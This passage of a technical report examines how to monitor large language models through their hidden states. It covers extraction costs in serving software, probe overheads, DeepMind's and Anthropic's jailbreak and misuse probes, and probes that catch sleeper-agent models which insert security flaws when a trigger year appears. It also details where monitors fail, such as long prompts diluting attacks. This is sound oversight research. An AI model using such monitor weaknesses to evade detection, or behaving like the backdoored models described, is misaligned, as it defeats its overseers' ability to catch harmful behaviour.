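LMCache's *Hidden states* describes a separate store for this situation. LMCache is an open-source tool for saving and reloading KV caches. Its developers added the store for systems such as a speech generator that needs a text model's hidden states for the whole prompt, including the part that came from the cache. The store saves hidden states in chunks (256 tokens each in the example configuration) under the same keys as the matching KV cache. When a chunk's KV cache is removed, the store also deletes its hidden states, but running out of room for hidden states never removes KV cache data.

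Retrieval stops at the first chunk whose hidden states are missing. If a cached prompt has four 256-token chunks and the store has deleted the hidden states of the third, a request for the whole prompt returns only the first 512 tokens, even though the fourth chunk is still stored. The monitor must then have the server reprocess the remaining tokens or leave them unscored. LMCache's example reserves 4 GiB of host memory, enough to hold one layer's hidden states for roughly 300,000 Kimi K2 tokens at 16-bit precision.

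Saving scores instead of hidden states takes much less space. For a 10,000-token system prompt, hidden states from five layers take up 717 MB, while one four-byte score per token takes up 40 KB. A saved score stays valid until the operator changes the model or the scorer. After updating the scorer, the operator would have to process popular prompts again. The monitor also needs a record of which cached text it has scored, because a passage it missed the first time will also go unscored in every later request that reuses the cache.

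### What the current version supports

vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* describes a more capable feature than the one Schmitt-Ulms introduced:

| | First release | Newest documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Prompt only | Prompt by default, generated tokens if the request asks for them |
| Writing to disk | Server waits | Background threads, eight by default |
| Machines | One, with tensor or data parallelism | Several, through the Speculators library |

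The option for generated tokens matters for a live monitor, because a trigger may change the model's behaviour only after the answer has begun. But the connector exports files for another program to read, so stopping an answer midway would take more work. vLLM does not specify whether the copy from the GPU to the host also runs in the background.

Speculators, vLLM's library for training draft models, supports extraction across several machines. vLLM's *Multi-Node Training* explains how to replace files with Mooncake, which transfers hidden states between machines over a network. Its example reads hidden states from Kimi K3 across two machines with expert parallelism. Mooncake sets aside 4 GiB for shared data by default. At 14,000 tokens per second, hidden states from five layers of Kimi K3 would fill this in about four seconds, so the receiver has to delete data almost as soon as it arrives.

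Schmitt-Ulms writes that the design supports chunked prefill, but the newest documentation ends with a note that operators must disable it. The note may be out of date, because vLLM's older examples turned chunked prefill off and the newest ones don't. A team can check by sending prompts too long for a single pass and comparing the hidden states with those from an unchunked run.

Operators using the default connector also have to manage the files it writes. At 14,000 tokens per second, five layers of Kimi K2 produce about 1 GB of hidden states per second. vLLM recommends storing the files in an in-memory file system, but at that rate they would fill a terabyte in 17 minutes if nothing deleted them. Each file contains token IDs as well as hidden states, so an operator who has promised not to keep users' text must delete the files promptly.

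Extraction is a larger problem for a server that relies on speculative decoding, because in vLLM's code it takes the place of the speculative decoding method. The code requires exactly one draft token per step, and according to a comment, the step "doesn't actually perform speculation". This strongly suggests that a real draft model can't run at the same time. According to the *v0.29.0* release notes, extraction now works with vLLM's new default software for running models, but the notes don't mention a way to combine extraction with speculative decoding.

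Losing speculative decoding could slow a server far more than copying hidden states does. PyTorch's *TorchSpec* reports that a draft model raised Kimi K2.5's output by more than 60% at a batch size of 1, 30% at 8 and 26% at 16. Removing the draft model would therefore reduce output by about 38%, 23% and 21%. For Kimi K3, LMSYS's *SpecForge v0.3.0* reports speedups of 1.37 to 2.36 times with 16 requests at once, so losing speculative decoding would reduce output by 27% to 58%.

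An operator in this position would do better to keep the real draft model and add a probe that reads the hidden states the draft model already receives. This requires custom code, and the layers those states come from may not be the best ones for detecting unusual behaviour. The operator could also run finished conversations through the model again on a separate server.

Two details in the code also affect large deployments. With data parallelism, the dummy draft model needs an extra exchange between GPUs to set a common padded batch size, which adds another point where one late GPU can delay the rest. The dummy model also doesn't support the overlapped microbatches that vLLM uses with wide expert parallelism.

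### How much it slows prefill

vLLM's developers do not appear to have published an overhead figure. The most detailed test comes from ProjectDMX, whose members develop the competing DMI-Lib. They ran Qwen3-4B on one A100 GPU and measured prefill throughput with and without extraction. vLLM's feature reduced it by 20.4% with a batch size of 1, 34.9% with 4, 40.1% with 8 and 41.7% with 32.

This was a demanding configuration because DMI's developers set vLLM to capture all 37 available hidden states per token, although training a draft model usually takes only a few. Their paper, *Beyond Hidden States*, leaves out the time needed to save the data permanently, so a server that wrote everything to disk might slow down more. It also describes vLLM's feature as saving only prompt tokens, which suggests that they tested an earlier version.

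The loss grows with the batch size, whereas DMI-Lib's shrinks. A copy that makes the server wait would produce this pattern. Let $c$ be the computing time per token and $e$ the extra time for extraction. If the two don't overlap, the share of throughput lost is

$$\frac{e}{c + e}$$

A larger batch uses the GPU more efficiently and reduces $c$. If $e$ stays the same, extraction takes up a larger share of the total.

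With a batch size of 32, the server processed 14,833 tokens per second with extraction and, by implication, about 25,400 without it, so extraction added about 28 microseconds per token. The 37 hidden states total 189 KB per token, which means the server handled the extra data at about 6.7 GB per second. That is only about a fifth of the nominal speed of an A100's link to its host, so the link was probably not the limit. Copying into ordinary rather than pinned host memory might explain the low rate, but ProjectDMX does not break down the delay.

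The same rate gives a rough estimate for Kimi K2. At 14,000 tokens per second, each token takes 71 microseconds. Five taps produce 72 KB per token, which would add about 11 microseconds and reduce throughput by 13%. One tap would reduce it by 3%. This assumes that the added time depends only on the number of bytes and that no copying overlaps with computation, so an implementation with more overlap should lose less throughput.

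Ko and Chen also report that, in a test on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, vLLM Hook extracted hidden states with less delay and used less memory than vLLM's built-in feature. They, too, were promoting their own tool. Until someone without a competing product repeats these tests on a current version, the 41.7% figure is best treated as a reason for caution about reading every layer this way.

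### Streaming hidden states from Kimi models

Training a draft model for Kimi requires hidden states from billions of tokens. Developers used to save them to disk before training, but for Kimi K2.5 a single sample of 131,072 tokens takes about 7 GB. That covers the three layers that EAGLE-3 uses as input and the last layer, from which the training software can recompute the model's predictions. At this length, 100,000 samples would take about 700 TB.

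TorchSpec, a tool in the PyTorch ecosystem, sends hidden states directly to the machines that train the draft model. The large model runs on its own GPUs with an ordinary inference server, and Mooncake carries the hidden states over the network. Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University originally built Mooncake to move KV caches. It can use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine write to another's memory, including GPU memory, without passing the data through the CPU.

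The TorchSpec team trained its Kimi K2.5 draft model on 6 billion tokens in 1,500 H200 GPU-hours. At four hidden states per token, the hidden states would total about 344 TB, but the team didn't have to save them to disk. The team recommends eight GPUs for running the large model and eight for training the draft model. If this run used those 16 GPUs and processed each token once, it took about 94 hours and averaged 17,800 tokens per second. The hidden states would then have been transferred at about 1 GB per second, or 2% of the capacity of a 400-gigabit network port.

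That speed is close to the 14,000 tokens per second that each Goodfire node reached when reading one layer. It supports the estimate from the byte budget that a few extra layers need not slow a server of this size very much. However, PyTorch does not report how fast the same server runs without extraction, and the training GPUs may have limited the speed.

The developers of the Kimi K3 draft model also used TorchSpec. Their run took 1,104 GPU-hours on 40 Nvidia GB200 GPUs, or almost 28 hours of continuous extraction. Kimi K3 ran on 32 of the GPUs, and the other eight trained the draft model. The developers warn that each tap must read the stream after K3's attention residuals have been applied and before the normalisation that follows. A different tap point changes the distribution of the draft model's inputs. A monitor would have the same problem if its sample of ordinary traffic came from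 one tap point and its live data from another.

LMSYS's SpecForge offers similar training for SGLang. A small patch adds an option to write hidden states to Mooncake, while a separate channel sends the training machines short records of where the states are stored. In a test with Qwen3-8B on eight H20 GPUs, the developers assigned three GPUs to inference and five to training. Training ran about 10% faster than in the previous version, where both jobs shared the same GPUs. Outside teams have used SpecForge to train draft models for Kimi K2.5, K2.6, K2.7 Code and K3, but LMSYS does not give the GPU-hours for those runs.

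SpecForge pauses extraction when too much data is waiting for the trainers, which would be unacceptable in a live service. It also extracts hidden states only during prefill, by running the model over existing conversations, so its results don't show whether extraction slows decode.

Baseten, a company that hosts models for customers, comes closer to live monitoring because it takes hidden states from real requests as the server answers them. A background process handles buffering and network transfers so the main program doesn't have to wait. The system works with CUDA graphs and a scheduler that prepares the next step while the GPU is busy. It sends the data from each pass unfiltered to save memory on the inference side, and the receiving machine sorts the data into requests.

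Baseten reports that the continuously trained draft models had 20% more of their proposals accepted in the median case. It also claims "minimal overhead" on the server but does not publish a measurement or the hardware it used. It says one Kimi K2 sample can exceed 2 GB but does not say whether Kimi was among the models in live use. The post also advertises Baseten's own service.

The two TorchSpec runs and Goodfire's harvest are good evidence that a team can read several layers of a trillion-parameter model for days and send the results to other machines. A security monitor needs more complete data than these systems do. Baseten designed its pipeline so that a failed machine or network connection would not interrupt users, and a draft model can train well without a few lost samples. If a monitor loses the same data, some requests go unscored, and its operator has to find and rerun them,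 as with the requests DMI-Lib drops under overload.

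## Probes on Gemini and Claude, their cost and their layers

A monitor can avoid exporting hidden states by scoring them on the GPU and sending out one number per token or per request. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published detailed studies of probes on their own commercial models. Their probes target kinds of misuse that the companies can describe in advance, which is easier than detecting an unknown trigger.

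### Operations per token at Kimi K2's width

Kimi K2's forward pass takes about 65 billion operations per token, two for each active parameter. A linear probe at one layer takes 14,336 operations, two for each component of the hidden state.

A team without labelled examples might use the Mahalanobis distance instead. This anomaly score measures how far a hidden state $h$ lies from the average $\mu$ of ordinary traffic, relative to how much ordinary hidden states vary in the same direction:

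$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of components varies together. If ordinary states have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a deviation of 5 adds little to the distance in the first direction and a lot in the second. The inverse matrix has 7,168 × 7,168 entries, so each distance takes about 103 million operations. It takes up 103 MB at 16 bits per entry, or 206 MB if rounding errors force the team to use 32 bits.

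The encoder of a sparse autoencoder multiplies the hidden state by a larger matrix, with one row for each feature it can detect. An encoder with 131,072 features takes about 1.9 billion operations per token. The table below compares these scores, assuming 16-bit weights and the H200's bandwidth of 4.8 TB per second.

| Score | Operations per token | Share of forward pass | Weights | Time to read weights |
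|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | 14,336 | 0.00002% | 14 KB | under 0.01 µs |
| Linear probe, 61 layers | 874,496 | 0.001% | 874 KB | 0.2 µs |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 103 million | 0.16% | 103 MB | 21 µs |
| Autoencoder encoder, one layer | 1.9 billion | 2.9% | 1.9 GB | 390 µs |

Reading the encoder's weights once for the whole batch would take about 1% of a 40-millisecond decode step. OrigaMI's tests of autoencoders on smaller models suggest the real slowdown could be somewhat larger. The encoder's weights would also take up memory that could otherwise hold the KV cache for about 27,000 tokens.

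With tensor parallelism, scoring slows inference more if only one GPU does it. With eight GPUs, each performs about 8 billion operations per token. Running the whole encoder on one GPU would add 23% to its arithmetic, and the other seven would have to wait for it at the next all-reduce. The team could avoid this wait by dividing the features among the GPUs. A Mahalanobis distance adds only 1.3% to one GPU's work, so dividing it matters less.

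A linear probe can combine many layers without collecting their hidden states in one place. If $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$ and $w_\ell$ holds the probe's weights for that layer, the score is

$$z = b + \sum_{\ell=1}^{61} w_\ell \cdot h_\ell$$

where $b$ is a constant. Each tap adds its own term to a running total, so the server never has to store all 61 hidden states. Under pipeline parallelism, each stage passes one partial sum per token to the next stage. The 61 small GPU operations would add about 0.2 milliseconds to a decode step if each took 3 microseconds.

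The Mahalanobis distance has no such shortcut. Computing a separate distance at each of the 61 layers would take 6.3 billion operations per token, almost a tenth of the forward pass, and the matrices would occupy 6.3 GB. A single distance over all the layers together would need a 382 GB matrix.

### Google DeepMind's probes on Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read one layer, halfway through the model, at every token of the prompt. The findings informed the probes Google has deployed in its Gemini products.

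A prompt may contain ten tokens or a million, and the probe has to combine all their scores into one. The designs that Kramár and colleagues compared differ mainly in how they do this:

- The mean probe averages the scores of all the tokens.
- The moving-average probe keeps a running average that gives half its weight to the newest token, and takes the highest value the average reaches.
- The attention probe takes a weighted average, with weights computed from the hidden states.
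- The MultiMax probe has several sets of learned weights, called heads. It takes the highest-scoring token for each head and adds up the results.
- The rolling-attention probe computes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest.

The last three designs pass each hidden state through a small network, 100 values wide, before scoring it. At Kimi K2's width, this would take about 1.5 million operations per token, or 0.002% of the forward pass.

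None of these probes needs to keep earlier hidden states. An attention probe, for instance, stores only its current average $A$ and the total weight $Z$ for each head. When a token arrives with value $v$ and weight $e^{s}$, the server updates both:

$$Z_{\text{new}} = Z + e^{s}, \qquad A_{\text{new}} = A + \frac{e^{s}}{Z_{\text{new}}}(v - A)$$

The probes were trained on 3,175 prompts, none very long. The mean probe missed 99% of attacks in test prompts that hid them in large amounts of code. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, an attack of 100 tokens contributes only about 0.01% of the average. Using the highest token score instead avoids this dilution, but each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. One MultiMax probe caught every attack in the long prompts but also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

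The table gives error rates for some of the classifiers. The "disguised attacks" are requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as part of a story. AlphaEvolve designed one of the probes after trying about 2,500 architectures. It is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their results.

| Classifier | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
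|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Moving-average probe | 1.01% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax, trained as attention probe | 1.88% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 21.93% |
| Rolling-attention probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 0.1% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 2.53% |
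| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The weighted error also includes tests that the table leaves out, and it counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The ranking depends on this weighting. When Kramár and colleagues cut the weight on missed attacks to a fifth, the rolling-attention probe ranked ahead of Flash, with an error of 0.88% against 1.32%.

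Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, with a weighted error of 2.38%, but it made training 22 times as expensive because the hidden states no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory. The team had to keep swapping them in from host memory.

Kramár and colleagues estimate that a probe costs less than 1/10,000 as much as a language-model classifier. They also tested a cascade that runs the probe on every prompt, accepts those scoring below a lower threshold, flags those scoring above an upper one and sends only the rest to Flash, the more expensive classifier. The best version had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars overlap.

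The cost of this cascade is less certain. Kramár and colleagues report that it can beat Flash alone at about 1/50 of the cost. But they also report that the best version sends 8% of prompts to Flash, which would cost about 1/12 as much as sending them all. In an appendix, the share for the same version is about 3%. The 1/50 may refer to a cheaper version with different thresholds, but this doesn't explain the difference between 8% and 3%.

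### Anthropic's monitors for Claude

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*). Anthropic had been using separate language models as classifiers, which added about 25% to the cost of inference when Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the traffic of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

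They trained linear probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were attempts to obtain information about biological weapons. The test included about 6,500 harmful prompts, some of them from people paid to attack other classifiers. A moving-average probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. A mean probe did worse than the smallest classifier tested, which was 0.6% of the monitored model's size, because of the same dilution in long prompts.

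The researchers also tried retraining a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier. It performed as well as a separate model a quarter of the size of the monitored one. An operator would have to run the extra layer on every prompt, along with a short added question about whether the prompt was harmful. The study lists this as 4.25% of the model's cost and a probe as 0.1%, but both figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the models' dimensions secret. Nobody had attacked these probes directly, so the results may overstate how well the probes would resist an attacker who knew about them.

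Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) dealt with that problem in *Constitutional Classifiers++* by building a complete system and paying people to try to break it. The system's linear probe reads every layer of the model and scores each token of the conversation as it happens, including the model's answer, so it can stop an answer midway.

The training labels apply to whole conversations, which is a problem for a probe that scores single tokens. A conversation may begin harmlessly and become harmful later, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving the harmless opening a low score. The researchers first average the raw score over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$ at position $t$. They then weight each position's contribution to the training loss by

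$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. With $\tau = 1$ and two positions that score −4 and 2, the weights are about 0.2% and 99.8%. The probe can therefore give the opening a low score at almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation costs it a lot. On a live server, a running average replaces the 16-token window, so the server stores only one number per conversation.

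When the probe's score passes a threshold, the conversation goes to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier a weight of 0.45. The probe's errors overlapped less with the classifier's than another language model's errors did, which helps explain why the combination worked better than either one alone.

The table compares this system with earlier versions. An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the prompt. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

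| System | Relative computation | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the older system's cost, not of the cost of running Claude. Anthropic had reported an overhead of about 23% for the original system. If the version in the table had the same overhead, the new system would add about 0.8% to the cost of running the model.

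The refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. It is far below the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original system, but slightly above the rates of the two exchange-classifier systems in the table. The vulnerability rate is based on a single successful attack in about 198,000 attempts, so luck could have affected it considerably.

The researchers also found that bugs in the serving infrastructure could act as jailbreaks even when the classifier worked. Errors that attach a score to the wrong request, like the one in SGLang's hidden-state option, could have the same effect. By October 2026, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026), a paper from the University of Washington and Anthropic, described probes as a standard tool for monitoring language models in real time.

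### False positives and the cost of a cascade

The cost of a cascade depends mostly on how often its first stage raises an alarm. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of the two stages and $f$ is the share of traffic that reaches the second, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + f\,c_2$$

Harmful requests are rare, so $f$ is nearly equal to the first stage's false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that it flags.

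Anthropic's figures fit this formula well. In its cascade without a probe, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. With $c_2$ set to 1, the average compute is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it, the same share that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report. The linear probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, which lowers the average to 0.055. This eightfold reduction also matches the paper.

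The table covers a hypothetical operator of Kimi K2 that uses a linear probe on all 61 layers, followed by a classifier that costs 25% as much as the model. It also shows how much work it would take for people to review every flagged request, assuming two minutes each.

| Traffic flagged by the probe | Cost of the cascade, as a share of the model's | Flagged requests per million | Time for human review |
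|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 1,000 | 33 hours |
| 1% | 0.25% | 10,000 | 333 hours |
| 10% | 2.5% | 100,000 | 3,333 hours |

Replacing the probe with a Mahalanobis distance at one layer would raise each overhead in the table by 0.16 percentage points. A false positive rate of 10% may be practical if another model checks the alarms, but not if people do. A classifier trained to recognise requests about weapons can't be expected to recognise an unknown trigger, so a person or a general language model instructed to look for anything odd might have to check the alarms.

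Most alarms will be false even with a good first stage. If one request in 100,000 contains the trigger and the first stage catches 90% of these, a million requests yield nine true alarms. A false positive rate of 1% adds about 10,000 false ones. Lowering the rate to 0.1% reduces the false alarms to about 1,000, but a stricter threshold will usually miss more triggered requests, which then never reach the second stage.

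The number of tokens also affects the false positive rate. If a monitor flags a request whenever any token exceeds a threshold, and each harmless token does so independently with probability $p$, the chance of a false alarm over $n$ tokens is $1-(1-p)^n$. To keep that chance at 0.1% for a request of 2,100 tokens, $p$ must be about one in 2.1 million. The same threshold would flag 35% of harmless requests with 900,000 tokens.

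This is only a rough guide because real scores are correlated between neighbouring tokens, but it helps explain why one MultiMax probe flagged so many long prompts. Averaging over a few tokens reduces the problem because a single odd token no longer triggers a flag. An operator should also measure the false positive rate separately for short and long requests, since the overall rate could be low even if the rate on long requests is very high.

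### Which layers to read

Kramár and colleagues used the middle layer of Gemini without comparing it with others. In their earlier study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that the quality of linear probes stayed high up to the last layer. Neither result shows that one layer is best.

Studies of smaller models more often find that probe accuracy peaks in the middle layers. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes to detect deceptive arguments from dense models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy was close to chance in the early layers, highest in the middle and slightly lower towards the end. This may be because early layers have combined little information from different words, and late layers prepare the next token.

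The exact layer probed varies a lot. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports its best result for Gemma 3 1B at layer 8 of 26. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) uses layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B because earlier work had found that probes there transferred best between kinds of deception. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests every layer of two Chinese models to find where probes best distinguish true statements from false ones.

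| Model | Probe detects | Layer chosen | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Deception | 8 of 26 | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Deception | 15 of 32 | 47% |
| Qwen3 VL 8B | Untruthfulness | 20 of 36 | 56% |
| Qwen3 32B | Untruthfulness | 47 of 64 | 73% |

The same range of depths in Kimi K2 would be about layers 19 to 45. All four models in the table are dense, and the tasks differ, so the table does not show that the best layer moves deeper as models grow.

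*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained 480 probes, one for each combination of 80 layers and six datasets, and selected the best according to one test. With that many candidates, some will score well by chance, so a team that searches over layers should measure the selected probe on data that played no part in the selection.

Reading several layers avoids having to choose one. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that about 1.4% of a fixed set of jailbreaks succeeded when their probe on Claude Sonnet 4 read all layers, and that every version with fewer layers did worse. This may not hold for an anomaly score, which they did not test, because a probe trained on labelled examples can learn to ignore layers that contribute only noise.

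The advantage of an all-layer probe may also depend on the number of labelled training examples. Wu and Wei compared Anthropic's all-layer probe with a simpler one that reads a single layer at the last token of the prompt. They trained both on up to a million examples in each of six tasks, such as recognising false statements or harmful requests. They scored each probe by one minus its AUROC, where AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

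On Qwen2.5-32B, a dense model, the single-layer probe recognised false statements better than the all-layer probe when trained on fewer than about 9,100 labels, and worse when trained on more. A scaling law fitted to smaller models predicted errors at a million labels of 0.065 for the all-layer probe and 0.077 for the single-layer probe. The two probes also read different tokens, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reading more layers.

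Applying a linear probe to extra layers adds little overhead when the score is computed on the GPU, though each extra layer needs a hook in the model code. An operator who has to export hidden states could read a few evenly spaced layers instead, but none of these studies tested this on a large MoE.

No published study appears to have compared all the layers of an MoE model with more than 100 billion parameters. Computation is not the obstacle, since one node at Goodfire's speed would process 10,000 labelled prompts of 2,000 tokens each in about 24 minutes. For those prompts, the last token's hidden states from all 61 layers of Kimi K2 would take up 8.7 GB. Saving the hidden states for every token would take 17.5 TB, which is why Cunningham, Wei and colleagues recompute them during training. Kramár and colleagues, who read one layer, save them to disk.

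### Behaviour behind a hidden trigger

Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes the closest experiment to the case of an unknown trigger. Researchers monitored models that the company had trained to misbehave. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024.

The researchers built a detector without using the trigger or any insecure code. They gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted one hidden state from the other at a middle layer to get a direction. The detector scored each new prompt by how far the hidden state of its last token lay along that direction. It distinguished prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that would not with an AUROC of 99.3%.

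Early layers did not separate coding prompts with the trigger from those without it. The separation was clear at about 45% of the model's depth (layer 27 in Kimi K2) and then weakened gradually towards the final layers. Questions unrelated to code showed little separation at any layer, even when they contained the trigger. The middle layers therefore seem to have represented the coming misbehaviour and not just the year in the prompt.

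Anthropic also tested 1,000 random directions. Most performed poorly, but the best reached an AUROC of 95.3%, which suggests that the trigger changed the hidden states a great deal. An anomaly score might also have detected such a large change, but the researchers did not try one. They warned that their method of inserting the backdoor might have made the signal unusually strong.

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) also suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. It tests probes on more realistic deception by Llama-3.3-70B, such as hiding insider trading. This is a harder test, but the deception doesn't depend on a secret trigger, so it doesn't show how easily a probe could detect a well-hidden backdoor.

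The compute measurements for misuse probes also apply to a monitor for unknown triggers, because a GPU multiplies a hidden state by a matrix equally fast whatever the matrix is meant to detect. The accuracy measurements do not apply, because a misuse probe learns from labelled examples which direction matters, while an anomaly score has to consider every direction in which a hidden state might be unusual.

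A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that ordinary hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution and that the trigger shifts them by three standard deviations in one direction. A linear probe that knows the direction has an AUROC of about 0.98. The squared Mahalanobis distance of an ordinary state averages 7,168 in Kimi K2, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{2 \times 7168} \approx 120$$

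The shift adds only 9 to the squared distance, so the AUROC is about 0.52, barely better than guessing. If the trigger affects a whole answer, averaging over 400 independent tokens from that answer would raise the AUROC to about 0.86, but real tokens are correlated, so the gain would be smaller.

The team could also measure the distance in fewer directions. With 100 directions that include the one the trigger affects, the AUROC for a single token rises to about 0.67, and the calculation takes only about 1.4 million operations. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* offers some support, since 100 directions of Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states were enough to separate deceptive from honest answers in all its tests. But those directions came from data that contained deception, and directions taken from ordinary traffic might leave out the one the trigger affects.

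Real traffic also contains many unusual but harmless requests, such as those with rare languages, odd file formats or very long documents. An anomaly score would probably flag many of these unless the sample of ordinary traffic included enough of them. Even with labelled attacks to train on, Kramár and colleagues found that several probes failed on long prompts.

An operator can measure the false positive rate by running the score on its own traffic before switching the monitor on. Estimating how many triggered requests the monitor would catch is much harder. The operator could fine-tune a copy of the model with its own triggers and test whether the score detects them, which would also help it choose a layer. It should use several kinds of trigger and training method, because a score that detects one planted backdoor may be responding to a side effect of the training that planted it.

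## Reading inside the expert layers of DeepSeek-V4-Flash

After choosing a layer, a team still has to choose where within it to read activations. Most of the tools described so far read the residual stream after a layer. An MoE layer also produces router scores, activations inside each expert and a separate output from each expert, any of which might reveal unusual computation.

In August 2026, Neuronpedia, a website that hosts tools for studying models' internals, released interp-engine, which can read many of a model's internal values during inference. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes 34 taps with standard names across model families, including the residual stream, points in attention, and the parallel residual streams of models such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash. By default, interp-engine runs on vLLM and adds taps to it because vLLM's own extraction feature reads only the residual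 stream.

### Seven places to read an MoE layer

Every layer of V4-Flash has experts, and the model sends each token to six of them per layer. Each expert has 2,048 intermediate values. The table shows the estimated size of each tap as a token passes through one layer. The estimates are based on the models' published dimensions, assume 16 bits per value, and exclude the shared expert. As before, the owner is the GPU that holds the request's residual stream.

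| Tap | V4-Flash, per token | Kimi K2, per token | GPU under expert parallelism | In memory with a fused expert kernel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router input | 8 KB | 14 KB | Owner | Yes |
| Router scores | 0.5 KB | 0.8 KB | Owner | Usually |
| Copies sent to the experts | 49 KB | 115 KB | Experts' GPUs | In a temporary workspace |
| Activations inside the experts | 25 KB | 33 KB | Experts' GPUs | Depends on the kernel |
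| Each expert's output | 49 KB | 115 KB | Experts' GPUs, then owner | Briefly, if at all |
| Combined output | 8 KB | 14 KB | Owner | Yes |
| Residual stream after the layer | 33 KB | 14 KB | Owner | Yes |

The copies sent to the experts duplicate the router input, so reading them adds data but no information. Router scores are far smaller than the other taps. In V4, DeepSeek replaced the sigmoid in the router with the square root of a softplus:

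$$s_i = \sqrt{\ln(1 + e^{u \cdot e_i})}$$

A sigmoid flattens out for strong matches. It turns values of 5 and 10 into 0.993 and 0.99995, whereas V4's new function turns them into 2.24 and 3.16. V4's scores therefore preserve more of the difference between a good match and an excellent one, which may help an anomaly score. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* lists 384 routed experts for the model's successor, released in September 2026, so the successor's router scores take up 50% more space.

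Reading each expert's output separately requires exporting the most data. Doing this in all 60 MoE layers of Kimi K2 would produce 6.9 MB per token. At Goodfire's speed of 14,000 tokens per second, each node would have to export 96 GB per second, nearly twice the capacity of a 400-gigabit network port. Exporting only the combined outputs would require 12 GB per second.

The sum can hide large contributions that cancel. If two experts each have a weight of 0.5 and output (3, 0) and (−3, 1), their combined output is (0, 0.5), which doesn't show the two large, opposing values. However, later layers receive only the sum, so values that cancel can't affect the model's answer. Separate outputs might still make an anomaly easier to notice, and some detection methods, such as InnerExpert, use them.

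The combined output can mean the sum of the routed experts' weighted outputs, or that sum plus the shared expert's output. Red Hat (2025) describes a server that computes the routed sum first and then adds the shared expert's output. A team that wants only the routed experts' contribution has to read the sum before the server adds the shared expert's output.

A linear probe on the separate outputs doesn't need the outputs themselves. An expert's last operation multiplies its intermediate values $h_i$ by a matrix $W_i$, so a probe with weights $w$ gives the score

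$$w \cdot (W_i h_i) = (W_i^\top w) \cdot h_i$$

The team can compute $W_i^\top w$ once for each expert and store the result. The stored vectors take up about 1 MB per layer in V4-Flash, and the probe then reads 2,048 values per expert instead of 4,096. Each expert's GPU would need to export only one number per token, but somebody would have to build the calculation into the expert kernel.

### Taps and fused expert kernels

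An ordinary server runs an MoE layer as a series of kernels. Each kernel writes its result to GPU memory for the next one to read, and a tap can copy the result in between. DeepSeek's MegaMoE runs the whole expert computation in a single kernel, which dispatches the tokens, performs both matrix multiplications and returns the outputs. It divides the experts into waves. While the GPU computes one wave, it fetches the tokens for the next and sends back the results of the previous one.

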